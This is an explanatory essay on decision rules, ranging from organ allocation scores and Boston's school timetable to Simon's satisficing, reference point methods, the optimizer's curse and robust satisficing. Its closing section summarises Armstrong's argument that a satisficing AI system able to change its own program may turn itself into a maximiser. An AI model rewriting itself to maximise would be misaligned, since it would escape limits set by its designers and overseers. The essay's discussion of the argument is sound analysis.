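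This doesn't show that the score stopped working. The pandemic disrupted transplants, and the proportion of patients who got one within a year has stayed well below its 2018/19 level. For the same reason, a simple comparison of the years before and after 2018 can't show how much of the early improvement came from the score. The simulations are more informative because they compare different rules for the same patients and livers, but they rely on predicted survival, which the critics doubt.

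### Quality of life and the review of the scheme

Survival also leaves out how patients live while they wait. One patient in the joint statement described years of doing little but napping on the sofa, without work or a social life. Such years do not raise a patient's score, and being in a stable condition lowers it, because longer predicted survival on the list means a lower score.

Patients with what the scheme calls variant syndromes, such as unbearable itching, may urgently want a transplant without being close to death. The computer randomly sets aside about 10 per cent of the livers for them, without using the score. This means nobody has to work out how many days of life are worth a year without itching, although somebody still had to choose the percentage.

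Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, are mostly ranked by the ordinary score. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, patients are typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. The charity adds that hospitals have helped some of them with livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, which centres still allocate themselves.

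Some complaints concern the process. The seven organisations found the score hard to understand and the weights on its variables unclear. PSC Support was also concerned that changes agreed years earlier had still not taken effect. A better target would not have prevented a mistake in September 2019, when an untested software change altered which patients the computer put forward for livers. The change took eight days to remove.

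British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes a formal review to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. PSC Support's statement reports several recommendations from a draft:

- The score should not use age without adjustment.
- Priority should depend on need, including quality of life as well as clinical measures.
- Patients should have a way to appeal against their priority.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.

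The draft acknowledged that no validated tools existed for measuring quality of life in this setting. But leaving quality of life out gives it a weight of zero, and even a rough measure may be better. Moving towards need would also change the target, not just correct it, and could lose some of the life-years that led Allen and colleagues to prefer the present score.

Patients saw no immediate change. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, lists two amendments, neither of which concerns the score. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that work on the likely impact of the recommendations was under way. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

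Heart patients got a faster and simpler remedy. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times longer than adults and will get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the second week of December 2026.

### Published weights for lungs

The United States took a different approach to lungs in March 2023, when its national transplant network began ranking patients by a composite allocation score, a weighted sum with a maximum of 100 points.

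| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Blood group, height or immune sensitivity that makes a match harder to find | 15 |
| Low travel costs and a short distance from the donor | 10 |

Like the British liver score, it doesn't count survival beyond five years. But it gives children separate points, so their priority doesn't depend on a survival prediction. Patients can also see how much weight each consideration gets, so someone who thinks distance should count for less knows which weight to challenge.

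To set the weights, the network asked clinicians, patients and members of the public to compare the criteria in pairs. Its lung committee then used simulations to see how different weights would affect each group of patients. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Dimitris Bertsimas, helped the committee explore the trade-offs.

A criterion's maximum points can be a misleading guide to its influence, which also depends on how much the candidates differ on it. Safety, for example, should carry a low weight when all the cars under review are about equally safe. Every child gets all 20 points for age, while few adults come close to 25 for urgency. Age can therefore matter more than urgency when a typical child is compared with a typical adult, even though its maximum is lower.

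Early monitoring found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, though the improvement can't all be credited to the score because the supply of donor lungs was also growing. The monitoring also found that patients with blood group O were getting fewer transplants than before. They can receive lungs only from group O donors, whose lungs can also go to patients with other blood groups. The network gave group O patients more points in September 2023, about six months after the launch.

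The score already included blood group, so the network only had to adjust the points. Quality of life is harder to add to the British liver score because there is not yet an agreed way to measure it. Publishing the weights made the error easier to find and correct, though it doesn't guarantee that the weights are right.

### Boston's school timetable

Bertsimas also worked on a timetable of school start times for Boston that never took effect. The city's public schools were spending more than $100 million a year on transport. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times, so the cost depends heavily on the timetable. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, describe the software they developed for the city.

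One program planned bus routes for schools with fixed opening times, which let the city run 50 fewer buses and saved $5 million a year. Another chose the opening times, which affected families much more directly.

The second program could weigh transport costs against other aims, including later starts for teenagers, whose health can suffer if school begins too early, and earlier finishes for young children. The city had asked families and staff which times they preferred. Under the resulting plan, the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary-school pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 per cent.

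Boston's school committee unanimously approved the reform in December 2017. When families saw the new times for their own schools, many were furious, and the city withdrew the plan within weeks. Because the number of buses was limited, starting teenagers later would have meant starting many younger children much earlier, some at about 7.15 a.m. Their school day would have ended early in the afternoon, leaving parents with fixed working hours to find or pay for childcare.

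The city's stated aims did not limit how far a school's times could move. Families had arranged jobs and childcare around the old timetable, and the plan would have disrupted those arrangements at most schools. The target did not score this disruption, so changing the weights on the existing aims could not have accounted for it properly. The process made this fault in the target worse, because families saw their own schools' times too late to influence the vote.

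The city could have asked the program to move each school by no more than half an hour, or to phase in larger changes over several years. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding omitted attributes at their current level. It would have protected families' existing arrangements, but it would also have preserved much of the old timetable, which, as defenders of the plan pointed out, gave white pupils more than their share of the popular times.

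## Satisficing: a minimum for every stakeholder

A half-hour limit on changes to Boston's school times would have protected every family equally, however much the city could have saved by changing a few schools' times by more. Herbert Simon built a theory of choice on minimums of this kind in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists at the time usually assumed that people know their options, can put a value on every outcome and can work out which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation, and proposed simpler rules that suit what people know and can calculate.

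### Simon's rule for groups

The simplest rule sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might accept any offer of $15,000 or more. Simon defended using only two grades against the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000. He argued that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Extra money above a certain price may also matter so little to the seller that two grades are a good approximation.

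He then extended the rule to choices with several pay-offs. The first case he listed was a decision by a group whose members want different things, which he thought no existing theory had handled satisfactorily. He also listed choices between values with no common denominator, such as salary and climate in a choice of jobs, and options with several possible consequences. In every case, an outcome is satisfactory if

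Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for all i.

For a group, Vᵢ is the pay-off to member i and kᵢ is that member's minimum. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) describe the list of minimums as a guaranteed pay-off. If the council guarantees each neighbourhood 40 points, plans C and D pass.

When an option could turn out in several ways, Simon considered it acceptable only if every possible outcome was satisfactory. The coin toss between plans A and B therefore fails, even though each neighbourhood's expected score is 55, because one neighbourhood is certain to end up with 10. This version of the rule needs no probabilities, but it is so strict that plan C would fail if it had a one-in-a-million chance of leaving South with 39.

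Such rules save calculation. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can go about 10²⁴ different ways. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions. The saving matters less now that computers are faster, and it doesn't matter when there are only four plans to compare. But Simon also argued that people generally lack "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off", which a faster computer can't supply.

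### When to stop looking

The rule doesn't settle the choice between C and D. Simon noted that people often examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. A council that did this and looked at D first would adopt it without considering C. The rule also doesn't guarantee that any option will pass.

People can deal with both problems by adjusting their aspiration levels, which tend to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. If the council raised its minimum from 40 to 45 after finding two acceptable plans, only C would pass. If it had started at 60, it would have had to lower the minimum to 50 before any plan passed.

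People can also keep their minimums and look for more options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

A seller with enough information can calculate the best threshold. Suppose a seller has three days to sell a house and gets one offer each day of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, all equally likely. On the third day they must take whatever is offered, which will be $15,000 on average. On the second day they should therefore refuse $10,000. A seller who waits until the second day will then get about $16,700 on average, so on the first day they should accept only $20,000.

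Simon derived the general rule that the seller should set the acceptance price at what they can expect to get by waiting. This threshold is just a way to maximise the expected sale price, and to set it the seller needs to know how likely each future offer is. A seller who doesn't know this can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

### Firms that attend to one goal at a time

Richard Cyert and James March applied Simon's ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who bargain over its goals. A typical firm has goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each goal is a separate constraint with its own acceptable level, so the members don't have to agree on how much profit a point of market share is worth.

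These goals often conflict. For example, a factory runs most cheaply at a steady pace, but customers' orders go up and down. Cyert and March thought firms seldom resolve such conflicts and instead attend to the goals one at a time. A firm might steady its production first and deal with unhappy customers later.

This avoids a lot of argument, but it can prevent people from finding a compromise. A council that worked this way might adopt plan B when South complained and plan A when North complained, and never consider plan C. Software, by contrast, can check every minimum at once.

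Firms can function with conflicting goals partly because they have what Cyert and March called organisational slack. This is the difference between a firm's resources and the payments it must make to keep everyone in the coalition. For example, wages or dividends may be higher than they need to be, so the firm can cut them somewhat in a bad year without anyone leaving. The council has slack under plan C, which gives each neighbourhood 10 points more than the minimum, but none under plan D. If a budget cut lowered each neighbourhood's score by 5 points, C would still meet every neighbourhood's minimum, but D would not.

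### Minimums in optimisation software

Linear programming gave engineers a tool for applying Simon's rule before he published it. In this planning method, the objective and all the constraints are linear, meaning they contain only fixed multiples of the quantities involved. Finding out whether any plan meets the constraints is a separate task from finding the best plan that does. Simon pointed out that a minimum pay-off is just one more constraint, so a planner who wants a satisfactory plan can skip the search for the best one.

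Many planners do both, by setting minimums for some things and optimising another. Simon gave the example of finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals. The council could maximise North's score while requiring at least 40 for South, and would then choose plan C. When the minimum is low, the choice depends heavily on whose score is maximised. If the council required only 10 points, it would choose A by maximising North's score and B by maximising South's.

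Goal programming treats the objectives more equally. The planner sets a target for each one, and the program minimises the deviations from the targets. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) describes several versions. The program can minimise the weighted sum of the deviations or the largest weighted deviation. It can also rank the goals by priority and consider a lower goal only when options tie on the higher ones.

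All these versions can select a dominated option. Suppose the council sets a target of 40 for each neighbourhood, and plan D scores 40 in both while plan C scores 50 in both. If the program penalises any deviation from the targets, it will prefer D. If it penalises only shortfalls, the two plans will tie, so it could still select D.

Ogryczak and Lahoda show that this can happen even when the targets are out of reach. In their example, two quantities should both be as low as possible, with targets of 0 and 3. The first can't go below 1. Goal programming gives no credit for doing better than a target, so it accepts a result of 1 and 3 even though 1 and 2 is possible.

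The reference point method gives credit for exceeding targets. In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) imagined a boss who sets a target for every objective and staff who look for a plan that meets them. If the staff can't meet the targets, they propose an undominated plan that comes as close as possible. If they can exceed the targets, they keep improving the plan until no objective can improve without another getting worse.

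In a simple version for the council, the program works out how far each neighbourhood is above or below its target, then chooses the plan for which the lower of the two margins is highest. A tiny bonus for the total breaks ties. The table gives the lower margin for each plan under four sets of targets.

| Targets for North and South | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
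| 40 and 40 | −30 | −30 | 10 | 0 | C |
| 52 and 52 | −42 | −42 | −2 | −12 | C |
| 90 and 10 | 0 | −80 | −40 | −50 | A |
| 10 and 90 | −80 | 0 | −40 | −50 | B |

The council can get A, B or C by changing the targets, but never D. Wierzbicki proved that this holds generally. A decision-maker can reach any undominated option by changing the targets, even one in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, where no weighted sum would select it.

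Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, mentions numerous projects that used the method at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria and elsewhere. Ogryczak and Lahoda call the approach quasi-satisficing, because the program optimises, but relative to targets that a person has set. They also describe an extension in which the person sets a required level and a desired level for each objective. The council could require 40 points for each neighbourhood and aim for 60.

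### Choosing less than the best

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be reasonable to choose D when C is available. Michael Slote defended this kind of choice in 1984. In one of his examples, a hotel manager offers a free cabin to a poor family whose car has broken down. The manager goes through the list of empty cabins until he finds one that is large enough and in good repair, without looking for the best one. Slote thought this was good enough. He also thought that someone who has had a good lunch can reasonably turn down a snack they would enjoy, because they are already satisfied.

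Philip Pettit replied in the same year that it can be sensible to stop searching, but not to choose the worse of two available options. If you know that one is better, you have a reason to choose it and no comparable reason to choose the other. On the first point, Tucker describes a consensus that people who don't know all their options may choose the best one they know of, provided it is good enough. This covers the hotel manager, who never found out which cabin was best, but not a council that has the scores for both C and D.

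Ben Bradley argued in 2006 that simple forms of satisficing also permit people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose plan C is about to go ahead, and an official intervenes to replace it with plan D. Each neighbourhood loses 10 points and nobody gains anything, but each still has 40, so the threshold rule allows the switch.

Some defenders of satisficing answer that morality should not demand too much of people, so we may do less than the best when the best would require a large sacrifice. This is a good defence of someone who gives generously to charity and keeps enough to live comfortably. But it doesn't justify choosing D over C, because C costs the council no more than D.

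*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, suggests that the appeal of satisficing depends on what we value. Hurka finds it very attractive to aim for a good enough level of subjective values such as happiness. He notes that a principle can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another. For example, we can at least understand Nietzsche's view that society should maximise the excellence of its most excellent members, but maximising the happiness of its happiest members has no appeal.

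A council with a list of scored plans can avoid the dispute by removing dominated options first. This never conflicts with the minimums, because if D is acceptable to everyone, any plan that dominates D is at least as good for everyone and so is acceptable too. The council still refuses to let a surplus in North make up for a shortfall in South, which is a separate matter from whether to settle for less than the best.

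Removing dominated options is harder when options arrive one at a time. A house seller can't compare today's offer with one nobody has made yet, and a council that keeps commissioning new plans in case one dominates C may delay building indefinitely.

### Thresholds as objective functions

A threshold rule amounts to maximising an objective that is 1 if an option meets the threshold and 0 otherwise, and Simon wrote it that way. Maximising is also a special case of satisficing. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) defines satisficing as choosing an option whose utility is at or above some threshold, and maximising sets that threshold at the highest utility available.

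The two rules still require different information. The council needs an exchange rate between North's points and South's to add the scores, but it can apply minimums with only a separate judgement of what is enough for each neighbourhood. Suppose the analysts rescore South on a scale from 0 to 200 and double its minimum to 80. C and D still pass and A and B still fail, but the unweighted totals for A and B, which were equal, become 120 and 210.

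The council needs an exchange rate again if it ranks plans by how far they exceed the minimums. Suppose a new plan, E, gives North 60 and South 48. With minimums of 40, E's margins are 20 and 8, while C's are 10 and 10, so C ranks first under the reference point method. If South's scale doubles, E's margins become 20 and 16 and C's become 10 and 20, so E ranks first. Somebody has to decide how many points above South's minimum count for as much as one point above North's. Wierzbicki considers such choices secondary, because the boss can still reach any undominated plan by moving the targets.

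One disadvantage of scoring options only as 0 or 1 is that a plan that gives South 39 points gets the same 0 as one that gives it nothing. This makes sense if the minimum marks a real change, such as the number of nurses below which a clinic has to close. If the minimum is just a round number, a small error in the scores can change whether a plan passes.

### Shadow prices

Economists may object, using shadow prices, that a minimum is really a weight. The shadow price of a constraint is how much worse the best result becomes when the constraint gets slightly stricter. In the diet problem, if requiring one more gram of protein adds 5p to the cost of the cheapest diet, the shadow price of protein is 5p a gram. If the cheapest diet already has more vitamin C than the minimum, requiring slightly more adds nothing to the cost, so the shadow price of vitamin C is zero.

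Now suppose the council can divide a budget of 100 units between the neighbourhoods in any way, and each neighbourhood's score is 10 times the square root of its share. The council maximises North's score and requires at least 60 for South. South then needs 36 units, which leaves North with 64 units and a score of 80. Raising South's minimum to 61 would reduce North's score to about 79.2, so the shadow price of a point for South is about three-quarters of a point for North. The council would have reached the same decision by maximising a weighted sum of the scores, with a weight of 1 on North and 0.75 on South.

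The objection is therefore partly right. A council that sets a minimum often commits itself to an exchange rate without discussing it, and should ask its analysts to calculate the rate. Wierzbicki explains that planners can work out the weights after solving the problem. In linear problems, the weights come from the dual program, a companion problem whose solution assigns a weight to each constraint.

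But a minimum implies different weights in different circumstances. The table shows what happens if the council's budget falls from 100 units to 64.

| | Original budget | Smaller budget, same weights | Smaller budget, same minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for North | 80 | 64 | 53 |
| Score for South | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Cost to North of one more point for South | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

The neighbourhoods share the cut under fixed weights, but with a fixed minimum for South, North bears all of it and ends up worse off than South. That may be right if South cannot manage with less than 60, perhaps because it has more elderly residents. If 60 is more than South needs, the council has protected South too much and should either lower the minimum or give North one as well.

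Setting a minimum can select an option that no weighted sum would select. An example is plan C on the council's list, which has the highest score for North among the plans that score at least 40 for South.

The budget example is different because the council can divide the money in any proportion and each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. As a result, the Pareto front curves outwards everywhere. When the front has this shape, a planner can find weights that give the same result as a given minimum.

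### Minimums that no plan can meet

If the council requires 52 points for each neighbourhood, none of the four plans passes. The coin toss between A and B passes only if the council applies the minimum to expected scores. The highest minimum that a single plan can meet for both neighbourhoods is 50. If North's minimum is raised to 51, only plan A meets it, and South's minimum can then be no higher than 10.

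Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, regard this as a serious weakness in Simon's approach. Thresholds that are too low waste opportunities, and ones that are too high rule out every option. Setting a good threshold is difficult without first finding out what the best options can achieve, which satisficing was meant to avoid. One party's minimum may also depend on what another party gets. South might accept 40 points if North had 50, but not if North had 100. A single number for South can't express this, although the council could also limit the gap between the neighbourhoods.

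Stirling and colleagues define "good enough" without aspiration levels. An option qualifies if its benefits at least match its costs, and if no other option has greater benefits without greater costs, or lower costs without lower benefits. The second condition excludes dominated options, but the first needs a common unit for benefits and costs. If North's gains count as benefits and South's losses as costs, the council again needs an exchange rate between the neighbourhoods.

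The objection that attainable minimums are hard to set is stronger when there are millions of options than when there are four. The council can see from its table that 50 is the limit. For larger problems, planners who use Wierzbicki's method can learn the limits as they go. Wierzbicki proposes first showing them the highest and lowest levels each objective can reach. They then set targets, look at the closest undominated option and several others near it, and change the targets if they wish.

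It is also useful to learn that no option is acceptable. A weighted sum doesn't show this, because it always ranks some plan first. If the council set minimums of 52, no plan would pass, and it would have to find more money, look for new plans or ask the neighbourhoods to accept less. It would also see from the scores that plan C is only 2 points short in each neighbourhood.

### Who sets the minimums

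Stakeholders can gain by exaggerating what they need. Suppose both neighbourhoods need 40 points, but North claims to need 90. No plan meets both minimums. Plan A leaves South 30 points short, and plan C leaves North 40 points short of its claim, so the reference point method chooses A. The exaggeration raises North's score from 50 to 100, and South does badly because it alone told the truth. If South also claims to need 90, A and B each leave one neighbourhood 80 points short of its claim, while C leaves both only 40 short, so the method goes back to C.

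The council could reduce this problem by basing the minimums on evidence that the neighbourhoods can't easily alter, such as the number of residents per doctor, or on a standard that applies everywhere. This gives officials more power, because they choose the standard. An official who wanted plan A could propose minimums of 51 for North and 10 for South. Neither number looks extreme, but only plan A meets both. In Wierzbicki's model, the boss fully controls the organisation by setting the targets, whatever the staff prefer.

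Several people can share the power to set the minimums. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki, in *Interactive Decision Support Systems*, used aspiration levels in software for committees to balance the members' opinions. For the council, a committee with members from both neighbourhoods would at least make it harder for one official to choose the minimums with a particular plan in mind. Setting the minimums before anyone sees the scores would also help.

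A minimum can be unfair even when a stakeholder reports it honestly. Jon Elster, a philosopher and social scientist, challenged defenders of satisficing to explain why people have the aspiration levels they do. Tyson's explanation is that attention is limited, so people may notice fewer of their own preferences when they have more options to compare. In his example, someone choosing among three options accepts only the best. When a fourth option is added that is worse than the other three, the same person accepts any of the original three. If real stakeholders behave this way, whoever draws up the list can lower the stakeholders' standards by adding options.

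Past experience can have a similar effect. Simon suggested that aspiration levels fall when satisfactory options are hard to find. If so, residents of South who have had poor services for years may say that 10 points is enough. Plan A would then pass, and the council could justify further neglect by citing the low expectations its past neglect had created. The council could prevent this by basing South's minimum on what residents of better-served neighbourhoods consider acceptable for themselves.

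## Satisficing when the forecasts are unreliable

Even a fair minimum for South protects its residents only if the chosen plan scores roughly what the analysts forecast. Forecasts can be too high or too low, but a council that picks a plan because of its forecast is more likely to pick one whose forecast is too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three plans are all truly worth 0, and the analysts' estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the council picks the plan with the highest one, which is usually too high because of random error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated that the chosen plan's estimate will be 0.85 on average. With ten plans, it will be 1.54. Software that searched a million such options would overestimate its choice by about 4.9.

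The curse also applies when some plans are better than others. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and the chosen plan's true value is no higher. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen plan as for the best plan, for which it averages zero.

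Errors that affect all the plans equally do less harm. Smith and Winkler imagine two options of equal value, with estimates that are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate has a 75 per cent chance of being too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50 per cent, and the winning estimate is right on average. A council that uses the same population forecast for every plan may get all the scores wrong without favouring any plan.

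### Accepting the first good estimate

A satisficer can also suffer from the curse, even though it doesn't look for the highest estimate. The table shows what happens if the council examines plans worth 0 one at a time and accepts the first whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

| Rule | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Highest of three estimates | 0.85 |
| Highest of ten estimates | 1.54 |
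| First estimate above 1 | 1.53 |
| First estimate above 0 | 0.80 |
| First estimate above −1 | 0.29 |

A demanding threshold is as misleading as picking the best of ten plans, because only a plan whose forecast happens to be much too optimistic can pass. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this as the most general form of the problem. Satisficing gives much more reliable estimates only when the threshold is low enough for most plans to pass.

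A modest threshold loses nothing here because all the plans have the same value. Suppose instead that their true values are −1, 0 and 1. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper reports that picking the plan with the highest estimate finds the best plan 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen plan's value by 0.54, not 0.22 as originally printed. The table compares this rule with accepting the first plan with an estimate above −1 when the plans arrive in random order.

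| | Highest estimate | First estimate above −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chosen plan | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| Average true value of the chosen plan | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Average overestimate | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The satisficing council is less disappointed but gets a worse plan. Disappointment matters if the council has promised residents a particular result or spent money in advance, but it is a poor reason to give up more than half of the benefit.

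### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend still looking for the best option but treating the estimates sceptically. The council combines each estimate with what it expected before the analysis, and gives less weight to estimates with larger errors.

Suppose South needs a better health service, and the council can either launch a new online clinic or extend the existing surgery. Analysts forecast a score of 70 for the online clinic, with a standard error of 20, and 60 for the extension, with a standard error of 5. Comparable services have averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores and errors follow normal distributions, the share of the forecast's departure from 50 that the council should believe is

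10² ÷ (10² + error²).

This is 20 per cent for the clinic and 80 per cent for the extension. The corrected scores are 54 and 58, so the extension comes first. If the average of 50 and the two spreads are right, choosing the highest corrected score produces no disappointment on average.

Ben-Haim objects that the council may not know these figures. If comparable services had averaged 70, the online clinic would still score 70 after the correction and the extension only 62. One remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the average and spread from a group of similar cases. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of another paper on the problem, both that paper and Smith and Winkler's use this approach. It works best when the council has many similar cases.

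*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than 60 years of research, explains why the available information matters so much. It uses "risk" for when we know every possible outcome and its probability, and "ambiguity" for when we know the outcomes but not their probabilities. Under "uncertainty", we can't list everything that might happen, as when planning a picnic, an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A problem can also be well defined but intractable, like chess, which has too many possible games for any computer to check.

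Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk, but can do better under uncertainty or when a problem is intractable. A bank with records of millions of similar loans is fairly close to risk, and should probably correct its estimates and optimise. A council choosing a health service for the next thirty years faces much more uncertainty. The review recommends testing rival rules on cases not used to design them, which the bank can do much more easily than the council.

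### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that still meets its threshold under the largest errors in the forecast. Ben-Haim developed a formal version called info-gap decision theory. For a single score, suppose the true value could differ from the forecast by up to h times some error scale. The worst possible score is then

forecast − h × error scale.

An option's robustness is the largest h for which this worst score still meets the threshold:

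robustness = (forecast − threshold) ÷ error scale.

If the forecast is below the threshold, the robustness is zero. The table applies the formula to the two health services, using the standard errors of 20 and 5 as the error scales.

| Threshold | Online clinic (forecast 70) | Extended surgery (forecast 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 55 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0 |

If South needs 40 points, the extension is the more robust choice even though its forecast is 10 points lower than the clinic's. The clinic becomes more robust once the threshold passes about 57 points, because the extension then has almost no margin left. The council has to choose a threshold and compare the sizes of the likely errors, but it doesn't need to know how comparable services performed.

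*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) defends robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. Its example is a 17-year-old choosing a college. The usual advice is to choose the college with the highest weighted sum of scores, but both the scores and the weights are guesses. A student who loves field biology at 17 may not love it at 20, and nobody can give a meaningful probability of getting on with a future roommate. Schwartz and colleagues suggest asking instead how wrong these guesses could be before a college became unsatisfactory.

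Schwartz and colleagues go further than Simon, arguing that even a perfect calculator would face this difficulty because the information doesn't exist. Their argument is therefore relevant to computers. They also acknowledge that a robust satisficer still maximises something, namely confidence in a good enough outcome.

That confidence may depend on probabilities. Ben-Haim shows that the more robust option is also more likely to meet the threshold if every option's true score follows the same type of distribution, centred on its forecast and with a spread proportional to its error scale. If the scores are normally distributed with the standard errors above, the online clinic has about a 93 per cent chance of scoring at least 40, and the extension more than 99.9 per cent. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether robust satisficing seems reasonable only because people implicitly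 assign probabilities in this way.

Robust satisficing does not remove the optimizer's curse either. If every option has the same error scale, the most robust option is the one with the highest forecast. With ten plans that are all worth 0, the council would choose the same plan as an optimiser and overestimate its value by the same 1.54. The method helps when some forecasts are more reliable than others, or when it leads the council to rely only on a threshold well below the forecast.

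### When the forecast may be far off

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has a more basic objection. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* argues that the theory examines only the area around the estimate and is a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) concludes that the theory suits small errors but is the wrong model for radical uncertainty.

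Suppose the council forecasts that South will have 1,000 schoolchildren, though the number could be from 500 to 4,000. A conventional school would score 60 with 700 to 1,300 pupils. Outside that range, it would have to close and would score 0. A school made of movable classrooms would score 60 with 800 to 4,000 pupils, and 30 with fewer than 800. The threshold for an acceptable score is 40.

| | Conventional school | Movable classrooms |
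|---|---|---|
| Numbers of pupils that meet the threshold | 700–1,300 | 800–4,000 |
| Smallest error that could cause failure | Just over 300 | Just over 200 |
| Score after failure | 0 | 30 |

Info-gap theory ranks the conventional school first because it remains satisfactory if the forecast is wrong by up to 300 in either direction. Yet the movable classrooms are satisfactory over a range more than five times as wide. Schwartz and colleagues describe robust satisficing as choosing the option that works in the widest range of futures, but the info-gap formula measures only the distance from the forecast to the nearest failure. This is the right measure if the forecast is unlikely to be wrong by more than 300. If the forecast of 1,000 is little better than a guess, Sniedovich is right and the council should prefer the movable classrooms.

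Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, use a formula that takes account of what happens after the threshold fails. Adapted to the schools, it requires that

shortfall below the threshold ≤ k × size of the forecast error

for every possible number of pupils. The planner chooses the option with the smallest k, which Long and colleagues call its fragility. The conventional school can fall 40 points short when the forecast is wrong by just over 300, so its fragility is about 13 points per 100 pupils. The movable classrooms can fall 10 points short when it is wrong by just over 200, which gives 5 points per 100 pupils, and so they come first.

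In the full version, the planner has historical data instead of a single forecast, and the error is the distance between the data and the true probability distribution. The formula covers every possible distribution, but it allows bigger shortfalls the further the true distribution is from the data. This answers part of Sniedovich's objection, but the method still starts from the data, so misleading data can lead to a bad choice.

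Long and colleagues contrast their method, robust satisficing, with robust optimisation, in which the planner decides how large an error to guard against and then chooses the plan with the best worst case within that limit. In one of their examples, a company stocks several locations before it knows the demand. Each unit costs 1 in advance or 2 in an emergency. If the company uses robust optimisation and guards only against total demand below about half the maximum, it orders nothing in advance, because in the worst case the demand appears wherever it has no stock. If it uses robust satisficing with a cost target above zero, it always orders some stock in advance and spreads it across the locations.

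In numerical studies of investment portfolios and stock levels, robust satisficing also performed better on new data. But the planner sets the target by finding the best result on the old data and then deciding how much of it to give up. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) similarly sets a target relative to the result of optimising with a prediction model. Unlike Simon's rule, these methods still require the planner to optimise, to find out what is achievable before trading some of it for reliability.

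### A system that is content with enough

A forecast can also be wrong because an unusual option has a harmful effect that nobody thought to score. In his 2011 post "Satisficers want to become maximisers" (listed in GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong challenged the idea that satisficing is safer because a system that needs only a good enough result has less reason to try extreme options.

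Armstrong considered a system whose goal is met once its expected utility reaches a set level, and that can change its own program or build another. A maximiser with the same utility function would achieve at least as much expected utility. Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore an easy way for the system to reach its threshold, and the threshold does not rule this out.

Becoming a maximiser is sometimes the only way for a satisficing system to reach its threshold. Suppose the threshold is an expected payoff of 9, and a game pays 8 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the player can take 9 or refuse it and get 10. A system that always accepts the 9 has an expected payoff of 8.5, which is below the threshold. If it becomes a maximiser before playing, it will refuse the 9, which raises its expected payoff to exactly 9.

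The objection shows only that such a system may maximise, since other acceptable actions may be available. It also matters less for software that chooses from a fixed list, such as the council's four plans, because none of them consists of building a maximiser. The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the expected value or to each possible outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million has an expected value of 10, so it passes an expected-value threshold of 9. Simon's stricter rule, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, would reject it.

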